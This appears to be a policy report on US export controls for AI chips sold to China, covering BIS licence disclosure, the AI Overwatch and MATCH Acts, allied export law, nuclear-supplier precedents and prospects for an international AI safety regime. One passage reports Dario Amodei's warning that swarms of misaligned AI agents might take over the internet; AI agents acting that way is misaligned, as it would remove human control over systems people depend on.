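The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), issued in January, announced the policy, but readers could not tell from it whether BIS would approve 10,000 chips or a million. The number BIS approved equals about 4 per cent of all the advanced AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

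BIS and the other departments that review licences had this information all along, as did any committee leader who asked for it. Nvidia and AMD each knew about their own applications. The approvals were hidden mainly from the public, other chip buyers, and any allied government that Washington had not briefed.

The records also suggest a rule that BIS had not announced. At least six approvals were each for about 75,000 chips from one supplier to one buyer. A limit per buyer is a likelier explanation than several companies choosing the same round number. BIS did not include such a limit in the conditions it published in January, so a new applicant would have had no official way to learn about it.

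According to the committee, every Nvidia and AMD application described the risk of diversion as "low". *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, compared the buyers' names with research by the New York Times and the data firm Strider Technologies. On 6 April, Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 H200s to Century Litong's Hong Kong subsidiary. According to the Times, a sister of Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, holds a large stake in Century Litong. Its owner also controls a maker of parts for Chinese radar and missiles.

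An application for a license does not show that it was granted, and a family tie does not prove that the chips would have been diverted. Still, outsiders could not test the exporter's claim until they knew the buyer's name.

Mast's committee stressed that BIS had approved sales to companies the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The criticism is fair for Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025, but the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June 2026, after the approvals. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, Nvidia replied that the licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

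The committee published the records six months after their last entry, during the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. Without the scandal, it might never have released them. Other governments could not rely on disclosure that depends on a majority in one American committee.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress is close to requiring advance notice of each such licence. The AI Overwatch Act would make BIS show two committees every proposed licence for advanced AI chips going to China or another "country of concern", a group that includes Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 2, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). David Sacks, then still at the White House, publicly criticised the bill.

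Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a detailed House version in June. At least 30 days before approving a licence, or 60 in late summer, BIS would send the committees the application and the proposed licence. They would see the quantity, the buyer and every condition. BIS would also have to certify, with its supporting analysis, that

- the licence has enforceable mechanisms to ensure that the buyer does not support a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities;
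- the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans;
- it would not harm American national security, or the country's lead in installed computing power.

Officials would find the last of these hard to apply consistently. A sale of 75,000 H200s to Alibaba adds to China's computing power and nothing to America's, so a strict official could never certify it, while a lenient one could call the effect too small to matter and certify nearly anything. Either way, BIS would not have to ask whether Alibaba tests its models for dangerous abilities.

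Under Mast's version, Congress could block a sale by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The president could veto it, and Congress has never stopped a foreign arms sale through the similar procedure for weapons. The resolution could disclose only the type and quantity of chips and who would receive them, but if Congress voted on a sale, the public would learn these most important facts before any chips left the country.

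Mast's text would also end existing licences for these buyers and ban sales of chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, a category that includes Nvidia's Blackwell chips. BIS would have to refuse all new applications until two weeks after the Commerce Department had given Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. American companies could send chips to their own data centres in most other countries without a licence if they met security standards, passed yearly audits or attestations and kept at least half their computing power in the United States.

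The U.S. Senate's April bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), requires the same notice and certifications but has no procedure for a joint resolution. In July, senators added a revised version to their defence bill. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips and narrower certifications covering American supply, existing restrictions on users, and remote access. The Korea Times reported that the White House later added terms on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

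The act is due to be in the final defence package with the Chip Security Act, but congressional leaders had not released the text by 4 December. Eastland reported that the ban on Blackwell-class chips would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues described the updated bill as a permanent ban. It is also unclear whether the final version will include the joint resolution.

The act would give Congress earlier and more regular information than it gets now, but would provide none to foreign governments or international inspectors.

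### Who needs to see what

Other governments need to know that the rules bind their rivals. If India let inspectors into its leading AI companies, it would want to know how many chips the United States was approving for Chinese developers and whether American developers were passing the same tests as Indian ones, but it would not need to read Alibaba's business plans.

Inspectors need far more detail than governments do. They need a register of clusters, the licence conditions and, to check compliance with a limit on training, records of how the clusters were used. They would also have to compare the results of location checks with sales and licensing files.

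The public mostly needs enough information to judge whether officials are doing their job, such as totals, standards and penalties. Publishing exact addresses would help thieves and saboteurs more than voters.

Regulated companies want to know the standard, the reasons if they fail it, and whether competitors faced the same treatment. But they also want to keep their own files from those competitors, which conflicts with that openness. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was not based on a published standard.

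### One licence under several systems

Nvidia's licence to sell 75,000 H200s to Alibaba shows what different systems would reveal. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so at 35 per cent utilisation the whole order could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, twice the training threshold in California's SB 53. A safety regulator would therefore want to know about the sale.

| System | What it would reveal about the sale | Who would learn it |
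|---|---|---|
| Present law | The general conditions for H200 sales | Everyone |
| Published totals | 75,000 more chips in a quarterly figure for China | Everyone |
| Published criteria and reasons | That BIS approved between 50,000 and 100,000 chips for a Chinese internet company, and which conditions it met | Everyone |
| Confidential access for inspectors | The full application, the conditions and the delivery sites | Inspectors |
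| Refusal notices | Nothing, because BIS approved the sale; after a refusal, the buyer, the product and a brief reason | Other supplier governments |

Publishing totals would be the easiest reform. BIS could have reported in May, without naming any buyer, that it had approved almost 880,000 chips for China. Totals protect secrets less well when there are few licences. If BIS approved only one sale to Brazil in a quarter, a national total would reveal that buyer's order, so BIS would have to combine figures for several countries or delay publication.

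**Published reasons** would help companies more, because they could learn from one another's cases. They would also have exposed the apparent limit of 75,000 chips per buyer. But the market has so few large customers that a description like "a Chinese internet company" would do little to hide the buyer's identity. BIS would also have to leave out any reason that came from an intelligence source, and it could abuse that exception to avoid explaining awkward decisions.

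American law already contains a model for giving inspectors confidential access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare certain chemicals and plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors to check them. *22 USC 6744* bars public disclosure of companies' confidential information but makes an exception for the organisation's Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors, and the Code of Federal Regulations has rules for passing the information on. Section 1761(h) has no such exception for an AI inspectorate, but Congress could add one in similar words.

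Nuclear exporters already use refusal notices. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell each other when they refuse a sale of dual-use goods, and consult before approving essentially the same sale themselves. A buyer refused by one member therefore cannot quietly get the goods from another. But the notices cover only refusals. An ally relying on similar notices for chips would not have learned that Washington had approved chips for Tencent, which it might have wanted to know before refusing its own companies' sales to China.

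Companies might respond to any of these systems by telling regulators less. Exporters cannot withhold much when they apply for a licence, because they need it. A developer has more choice about reporting a near miss in its own laboratory, and may keep quiet if it expects a political committee to publish the report. A safety regime that depends on such reports would need stronger confidentiality guarantees than section 1761(h) gives, at least for information that companies volunteer.

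### Publishing the verdict but not the file

The IAEA combines strict secrecy with regular public findings. Its standard safeguards agreements bar it from publishing what inspectors learn or sharing it with other governments, apart from limited reports to its 35-country Board of Governors. Each year it publishes its conclusions in a Safeguards Statement. For countries that accept broader inspections, it can conclude, once it has completed its assessment, that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For most others, it concludes only that the material they declared remained in peaceful use. Readers can therefore tell how much the inspectors were able to check.

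When inspectors find a serious problem, more governments learn the details. In 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and the following year it reported the case to the United Nations Security Council.

An AI inspectorate could work in a similar way. It might announce that every declared cluster in China and the United States had stayed within the agreed limits, without publishing where Alibaba's chips were or what they were computing. A Chinese official could give this finding some weight if Chinese inspectors had worked on it and the same body had examined data centres in Texas, but it would convince few people in Beijing if it came from BIS.

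Published conclusions are reliable only if inspectors have enough access. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA had found no diversion of the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq was running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. After the war, the agency sought wider rights to look for undeclared sites. An AI inspectorate that checked only registered clusters could similarly miss unregistered ones, and outsiders would be less likely to notice because its files would be secret.

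## Would allied governments carry their chip controls over into a safety regime?

A joint inspectorate would need the support of several governments, which would most likely come from the supplier coalition. No member controls the whole supply of chipmaking tools. In 2024 the United States accounted for 41 per cent of the value added in chipmaking tools, and Europe and Japan for 24 per cent each, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

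Allied governments have no treaty on chips. Each runs its own controls under its own laws, and several tightened them only after Washington pressed them. They acted because of China's military and their alliance with the United States, so a safety regime would require a new commitment from them.

### How the coalition works now

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence to persuade them to keep these machines out of China (Allen and Goldston, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, CSIS, 2025). After the United States imposed chip controls in October 2022, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed with Washington to restrict exports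 of more of their chipmaking tools, but the three governments have never published a text.

Japan and the Netherlands announced their new controls in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September, respectively, so Chinese factories had months to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. The allied rules were also looser than the American ones. Reuters reported that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial to export license applications, and neither government stopped its citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

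South Korea held back because it feared Chinese retaliation and because Samsung and SK Hynix had spent more than $20 billion on factories in China. In December 2024 Washington applied its foreign direct product rule to South Korean chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, but left open an exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is guided mostly by American law. It stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, but press reports in 2024 found that chips it made for another Chinese firm, Sophgo, had reached Huawei.

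Allied ministers have described their controls as applying to everyone. Japan's trade minister said in 2023 that he did not have "one particular country in mind". His Dutch counterpart called her policy "country-neutral" and said officials judge each application by the product, its use, its user and its destination. These descriptions were partly diplomatic cover, since both governments acted at Washington's request and knew the controls would mainly affect China. But the Dutch approach means that a licensing officer could weigh a buyer's safety record without the government first removing a rule based on where the buyer is headquartered.

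### Which governments could act for a safety reason

Most allied controls come from lists that governments agree on in international groups and then copy into national law. To control AI chips for safety, a government would need the power to add goods to its list on its own, and a legal purpose broad enough to include safety. The European Commission has admitted that the European Union as a whole cannot add goods on its own, though member states can under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation.

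The table follows Allen and Goldston's account of the law in March 2025, except for the purposes of Taiwan's law, which come from its Foreign Trade Act. The judgements about safety are inferred from the laws' wording, because no ally has tried to control chips for safety reasons.

| Government | Legal ground for adding goods | Use on chipmaking tools | Would it cover safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Public security, including preventing terrorism, and human rights | Several sets of controls since 2023 | Yes for terrorism; probably for loss of control |
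| Germany | Essential security interests, foreign relations, public order or security | Wafer inspection and etching tools, 2024 | Yes; the widest wording of the five |
| Japan | International peace and security | 23 types of tool, 2023, with more proposed in 2025 | Yes for weapons; doubtful for accidents |
| South Korea | International regimes or "equivalent" cooperation among governments | None | Only if other governments act too |
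| Taiwan | National security and international cooperation | 12 categories of tool, for China | Probably, under an agreement with others |

European law offers the most promising basis for extending chip controls to AI safety. In cases about trade and free movement, the EU's highest court has treated threats to the survival of the population as a matter of public security. A Dutch minister could therefore argue that an AI system nobody could control was such a threat, even if nobody had meant any harm. That argument would be much harder to make under the American statute, because most of its purposes concern hostile people.

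South Korea's law once allowed the government to control only what the established international groups had listed. In August 2024, parliament widened the law to include other cooperation among governments. Because the new power depends on such cooperation, South Korea could not easily use it to lead on AI safety, but a safety agreement among the suppliers might give it the legal basis to join.

The larger gaps concern what happens after a sale. None of these governments has a real equivalent of the American rule on foreign-made goods. When Japan restricted exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. EU members also have no counterpart to the Entity List, so barring a particular developer would require sanctions, which all 27 governments must approve. Their controls on services cover only weapons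 and military uses, so Dutch export law would not stop a Dutch cloud company from renting a huge cluster to a developer that had refused every safety test.

Allied law matters if a safety regime must hold American developers to a common standard, as Belfield's agreement would require in principle. The United States already claims jurisdiction over nearly every advanced AI chip wherever it is made, which is enough if Washington sets the conditions and foreigners must meet them. But a Taiwanese or Dutch government could not use American export law to bind American developers. The Dutch licensing system would suit that purpose better, since a country-neutral rule can apply to a chipmaking machine going to Arizona as well as one going to Shanghai.

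### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement is a poor vehicle

Governments already have a forum for agreeing on what to control, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members. Since 1996 they have kept common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each member licenses exports under its own laws. The arrangement replaced COCOM, the committee through which Western countries limited sales to the Soviet bloc. Neither China nor Taiwan is a member, but Taiwan copies the lists.

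Every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement must consent before an item goes on its control list, and Russia is a member. The European Commission complained in a paper that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies. Members usually have only one chance a year to add items, and CSIS found that an addition can take up to three years even when conditions are favourable. If Nvidia's fastest chips keep getting 69 per cent faster each year, they will be nearly five times as fast after three years.

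An earlier attempt to control the misuse of software moved slowly even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for creating and running "intrusion software", which breaks into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording would stop them from sharing information about flaws, and members narrowed it in 2017. The United States did not put the control into force until 2022.

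Wassenaar would suit a safety regime better than it suits the security controls in one respect. Its founding document forbids members to direct it "against any state or group of states", which rules out a control aimed at China but not one that applies to all large buyers. But members would only be expected to require a licence for listed items. Each government would decide whether to grant the licence, and Wassenaar has no inspectors to check whether a buyer had kept its promises.

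Like-minded governments have begun to work around Russia by adopting the same controls nationally, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". They could list AI chips for safety reasons in the same way. That would require negotiators who understand chip technology in detail, but CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar and lost long-serving experts who negotiated earlier deals.

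### The MATCH Act

Congress is about to try a more forceful way of aligning the allies. The MATCH Act, one of the three chip-control bills in the annual defence package, would give allied governments a few months to match American controls on chipmaking tools. If they did not, the United States would impose the controls on their companies. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), a Republican sponsor, says the bill is meant to stop tools that support China's military modernization, "in the interests of our collective national security".

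The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would give officials 60 days from enactment to list the tools and Chinese factories to be covered. They would start negotiating at once, and 150 days after enactment they would have to certify that every allied supplier had adopted equivalent controls or name those that had not. They could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the allies were taking "concrete, verifiable steps". If the president signs the package in late December, the deadline will fall in late May 2027, or late August with the extension.

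If an ally did not comply, Washington would claim jurisdiction over its tools, restrict the American parts in them, or both. ASML would find this hard to avoid, since it makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that companies that defied the rules could, in theory, face fines, seizure of assets and the loss of American technology. Washington could lift its controls from a country that adopted its own. If that country later weakened them, Washington would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days. The MATCH Act would expire after five years.

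ASML already needs Dutch licences for its best deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV. The act would restrict most of the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its total sales to come from China this year.

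The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill for months. On 25 November its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Netherlands was focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed" (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Germany has objected too. By 4 December the bill had survived with few changes, according to Eastland. The main concession was on maintenance of machines already in China. Earlier versions would have led to a refusal of all such work at the covered factories, while the revised text requires companies to get American permission. The administration had given technical advice on the bill by mid-November but had not endorsed it, The Korea Times reports.

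### Can compelled alignment become consent?

The MATCH Act could leave allies better equipped to run a safety regime. A government that wanted its own officials, rather than Washington, to decide its companies' export license applications would have to write broader controls, hire more licensing staff and track what happened to its companies' machines in China. It could then use the same staff and legal powers to enforce a safety rule.

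But the House bill would require allies to refuse every licence for covered Chinese factories, so for as long as the act lasted, they could not offer these factories tools in return for safety commitments. A Dutch official who approved a machine for a factory that had accepted international inspectors would risk bringing back American jurisdiction. The ban on trading tools matters less for the main safety proposals, because they would offer China chips and keep the restrictions on tools. An ally that agreed to a similar rule for chips would have much less to bargain with.

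European objections are partly about money and partly about who decides security policy. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country is responsible for its own security policy and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker, complains that Washington wants to block European machines while letting American firms sell AI chips to China. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, says that Russia is Europe's main security problem and that Europeans have reason to doubt whether Washington shares that concern.

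A safety rule would address some of these objections. The EU already regulates the largest models, and South Korea has had a law with safety duties for powerful AI systems since January 2026, so neither would need persuading that AI safety matters. A rule that also covered American developers would answer Groothuis's complaint about double standards. It might also provoke less retaliation from Beijing than a rule written to deny technology to China.

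Europe buys chips as well as supplying the tools to make them, however. When the AI Diffusion Rule came out, two vice-presidents of the European Commission replied that the EU should be able to buy American chips "without limitations". They would be unlikely to welcome a safety condition that let BIS decide whether a French developer could buy chips. The EU would more easily accept an agreement in which it helped to write the standard and judge compliance, but Washington would have to give up control that the MATCH Act is designed to extend. Taiwan and South Korea would probably follow the United States into a safety regime, but they are unlikely to lead one that it opposed because they rely on American protection.

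The allies have a newer joint body, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with seven signatories. By August 2026 it had 24 members, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, according to AI Central. It works on securing supplies of minerals, energy, chips and advanced manufacturing, and AI Central's description includes no duty to test models or report training runs. China's rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, concentrates on governance standards. Pax Silica could host talks on a safety rule, but its members joined to secure their supplies, and making supply conditional on safety would be a different commitment.

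### How nuclear suppliers came to set conditions

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closest precedent for turning export controls into a general condition of supply. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year seven suppliers, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London, and they published common guidelines in 1978.

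The first guidelines required a buyer to accept IAEA inspections of whatever it bought, protect it from theft and get consent before passing it on. Members also promised restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. But a buyer could still run a secret or uninspected plant alongside the inspected one, and several countries did keep facilities outside inspection.

The United States tried to close this gap alone. A 1978 law barred most American nuclear sales to countries that did not have comprehensive safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. India refused, so the United States stopped supplying fuel for its Tarapur reactors, and France supplied it instead under an arrangement that Washington accepted in 1982. Other big suppliers adopted the stricter condition only in the early 1990s. In April 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret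 weapons programme, the whole group made comprehensive safeguards a condition of new sales to countries without recognised nuclear weapons.

By 1992 most countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had already promised to accept these safeguards. The new condition added nothing to their obligations and mainly affected a few holdouts such as India, Pakistan and Israel. Suppliers could also check whether a buyer had a comprehensive agreement in force with the IAEA instead of judging its nuclear programme themselves.

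The group decides by consensus, like Wassenaar, and Russia belongs to both. Its members could agree in 1992 because Moscow and Washington both wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small. The consensus rule is a much greater obstacle when members disagree about what the controls are for.

The group did not apply the condition to everyone. After the United States made a civil nuclear agreement with India, it asked the group for an exception, and the members agreed in September 2008. India promised to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and to continue its pause in nuclear testing, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. Supporters could say that the deal put more Indian reactors under inspection. Critics replied that India had obtained the main benefit of the treaty without joining it, and Pakistan asked for the same treatment. China, which had joined the group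 in 2004, then built more reactors in Pakistan and argued that an older contract allowed them. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the other members could do little except object.

An AI coalition should expect similar requests. The United Arab Emirates already has special terms from BIS, and an American president who had negotiated large investments with a partner country would have good reason to seek an exception for it.

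### What the chip suppliers lack

AI has no treaty comparable to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so no group of buyers has already accepted the obligation that a supplier would want to enforce. A first safety condition would therefore be new to almost everyone. The AI Diffusion Rule ran into trouble partly for this reason.

AI also has no inspectorate that suppliers could rely on. Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom test models, but none certifies whether other countries' developers have met a common standard. If the Dutch and American governments disagreed about a buyer, they would have no neutral finding to settle the dispute. Each would judge by its own evidence, and foreign companies would suspect that commercial interests had influenced the result.

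Chip suppliers are harder to replace than the nuclear suppliers of the 1970s were. India could buy fuel from France when the United States stopped supplying it, but nobody outside China can yet replace ASML's most advanced machines or TSMC's capacity. If five governments agreed on a condition, they could therefore make it effective quickly. They would still have to agree, and Washington is currently threatening to impose its own jurisdiction on two of them over a narrower question.

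The suppliers could begin with conditions on the goods themselves, like those of 1978. Each government could require buyers to keep AI chips secure, allow location checks and ask permission before passing the chips on. Officials could check compliance without evaluating anyone's models. The Netherlands and Germany would probably need new laws to extend such conditions to resales abroad and rented computing power. A condition like that of 1992, covering every large cluster and training run in the buyer's country, would first require an agreement for buyers to sign and inspectors to verify compliance.

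## Does aiming the controls at China rule out a global regime or give it leverage?

The supplier governments could attach conditions to chip sales without asking Beijing, but inspectors can enter a Chinese data centre only if the Chinese government lets them in. A limit on training runs also needs Beijing's consent, because developers elsewhere would not keep to it for long while Chinese competitors ignored it. Critics of the present controls doubt that Beijing will ever consent to a limit proposed by a rival that is trying to hold China back. Supporters think the controls give the United States enough of a lead to slow down safely, and something to offer China in return for slowing down too.

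### Would China join rules written by a rival?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His plan has three steps, which he says can overlap. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

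According to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The plan was easy to read that way, since democracies would mostly write the rules before asking China to accept them. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a closed group cannot govern dangers such as a pathogen designed with a model's help, because they would threaten people in every bloc.

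In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China has since launched. Critics can cite it as a sign that Beijing will build a separate system instead of joining an American one. But a government that founds such a body wants international rules and a say in writing them, so it might join a regime it had helped to found.

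China has previously accepted a regime that it had condemned, but with privileged status. In the 1960s it denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a device of the two superpowers, then joined in 1992 as one of the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

Beijing has also made an agreement on AI while the chip controls were in force. In November 2024, two years after the first controls, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. Neither government gave up anything it wanted, and neither accepted inspections. The agreement shows that containment does not rule out every deal, but it is weak evidence that China would accept limits on training.

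### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics also argue that every restriction gives Chinese firms another reason to buy from Huawei, which then has more money to improve its chips. If they are right, the restrictions are weakening American control over chip supply before anyone has used that control for safety. As an early example, Chatham House cites the Mate 60 Pro, a phone Huawei released in 2023 despite American controls meant to keep the company out of the market for fast mobile technology.

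Events since the United States eased the controls suggest that Beijing would pursue self-reliance anyway. After President Trump agreed to H200 sales, Chinese technology companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million of the chips for 2026. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) notes that the Chinese government then reportedly indicated it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances, and attributes this reluctance to domestic industrial policy.

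GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* makes a similar point against Nvidia's long-standing argument that exports would keep China dependent on American technology. China already depends on American chips, which is why people smuggle them there, but it is still spending heavily on its own chip industry.

This evidence is also awkward for supporters of the controls. If Beijing turns down chips that Washington has already offered, a promise of more chips may not persuade it to accept inspectors. However, the H200 offer was a poor test because the chip is older, the American government wanted a quarter of the revenue, and Chinese officials worried that Nvidia could track it. Beijing might respond differently to an offer of Nvidia's newest chips.

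Chinese chip output is still small. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an analysis that puts Huawei's aggregate computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output could double and the percentage would still halve if Nvidia's output grew fourfold. The figures leave out other Chinese chipmakers, and Anthropic cited them in a policy paper to argue for keeping the American lead. Market share can make Chinese output look larger, because Chinese suppliers can win most of their home market without making many chips if few foreign chips get in.

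Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking tools probably have opposite effects on Chinese self-reliance. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on the best lithography machines limits how many chips Huawei's factories can make for them. An American president who wanted to delay self-reliance could therefore relax the chip controls and keep the tool controls, as the MIRI draft treaty would do for members.

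### Who else thinks safety is a cover?

Governments outside China have their own reasons to distrust an American safety rule. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through access to chips. Researchers who want a safety regime start from the same idea, so a foreign official could easily assume that the controls and the safety regime are one project.

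Anthropic has made the safety case for chip controls harder to separate from the case for keeping democracies ahead. It wrote in its policy paper that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", and four months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down for safety. The company competes with Chinese developers and is preparing to go public, so controls on its rivals would help it even if they made nobody safer. That interest does not make Amodei's argument wrong, but it makes him a poor messenger in Beijing, and perhaps in New Delhi.

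Chatham House describes a different worry among American allies. Washington has changed its chip policy so often that suppliers such as Japan and the Netherlands cannot plan around it, and many governments are building their own AI infrastructure to avoid relying on systems they don't control. Washington could address many of these doubts by binding American developers to the safety rule, without easing any controls on China.

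### Could the United States slow down alone?

Amodei argues that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead, and he fears that China would then be able to "militarily dominate democracies". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises this limit on slowing down. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had described export controls as a way to preserve options until governments were ready for stronger measures.

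His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), asks the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might follow. He expects that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate.

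How much a country can slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of the lead and how fast the field moves. The computing power behind the largest models doubles about every six months, so a country with twice its rival's computing power is about six months ahead, and one with ten times as much is about 20 months ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage and estimates that the safety rules now under discussion would reduce it by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. At the same doubling rate, a 2 per cent reduction would shorten the lead by about five days.

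Tests, audits and incident reports could therefore begin now, whatever China does. Amodei accepts that the United States has room for reasonable precautions. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would go further and thinks Amodei understates the lead. A real speed limit would depend more on China, since a one-year delay would use up more than half of a 20-month lead.

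America's lead is probably shorter than its advantage in computing power would imply. Chinese models remain close to the best American ones, which Anthropic blames partly on smuggled chips and data centres abroad. Amodei also wants to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models, a technique that lets them catch up with far less computing power. If the lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, Amodei's condition leaves very little room for pacing until the lead grows.

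His timetable is the weakest part of the argument. In September he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. But the lead that he expects to make a deal possible would take three to five years to build. If both estimates are correct, China would start negotiating long after the danger had arrived, and the democracies would have to rely on their own pacing until then.

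Bauschard also cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AI with general human abilities, it might move against Taiwan or try to sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This is speculation about Chinese leaders' thinking, but most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so even a small chance of such a war matters to any regime that works by controlling chips.

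### How wide could the gap become?

In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how two American policies would affect the computing gap, which it measures as the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power Chinese firms can use. Under a transactional policy, President Trump would let Chinese companies rent American computing power through the largest American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington would police remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium thinks neither policy makes sense unless the United States first stops smuggling and unregulated renting.

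Strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027, from 6x to 12x. Under the transactional policy, it would peak at 7x that year. By 2030 the result would depend heavily on how many chips China could make. The last two columns below follow from Rhodium's ratios and the six-month trend.

| Policy and Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030 | Chinese computing power if the US has 100 | Rough American lead |
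|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, weak production | 5x | 20 | 14 months |
| Transactional, strong production | 3x | 33 | 10 months |
| Strict enforcement, weak production | 17x | 6 | 25 months |
| Strict enforcement, strong production | 5x | 20 | 14 months |

The estimate for 2027 agrees fairly well with ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, which estimates that chips rented abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. If China lost all of that, a 6x gap would become 10x, and an end to smuggling and H200 sales could plausibly account for the rest. ChinaTalk also warns of a "Northern Virginia problem". Because the November 2026 rule does not apply inside the United States, Chinese companies may move their rented computing from Malaysia to the suburbs of Washington.

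Doubling the gap adds about six months to the American lead, which is all the extra pacing that strict enforcement would allow in 2027. By 2030, strict enforcement could allow nearly a year more than the transactional policy if Chinese production were weak, and about four months more if it were strong.

Critics would say that strict enforcement makes strong Chinese production more likely, and Rhodium's ranges leave that possibility open. Suppose the transactional policy kept Chinese firms buying American computing power, so that domestic production stayed weak, while enforcement pushed Beijing to build strong production. The gap in 2030 would then be 5x under either policy. Enforcement would have given the United States a wider lead in 2027, but that extra lead would be gone by 2030, about when Amodei expects the lead to help in negotiations.

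That is the critics' strongest argument, but the H200 episode is evidence against it. Chinese officials restricted purchases even when American chips were available, so looser controls would probably not have kept Chinese production weak. Rhodium itself expects Washington to drift between the two policies, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and the president's technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence. Meanwhile, it expects Beijing to keep building its own industry.

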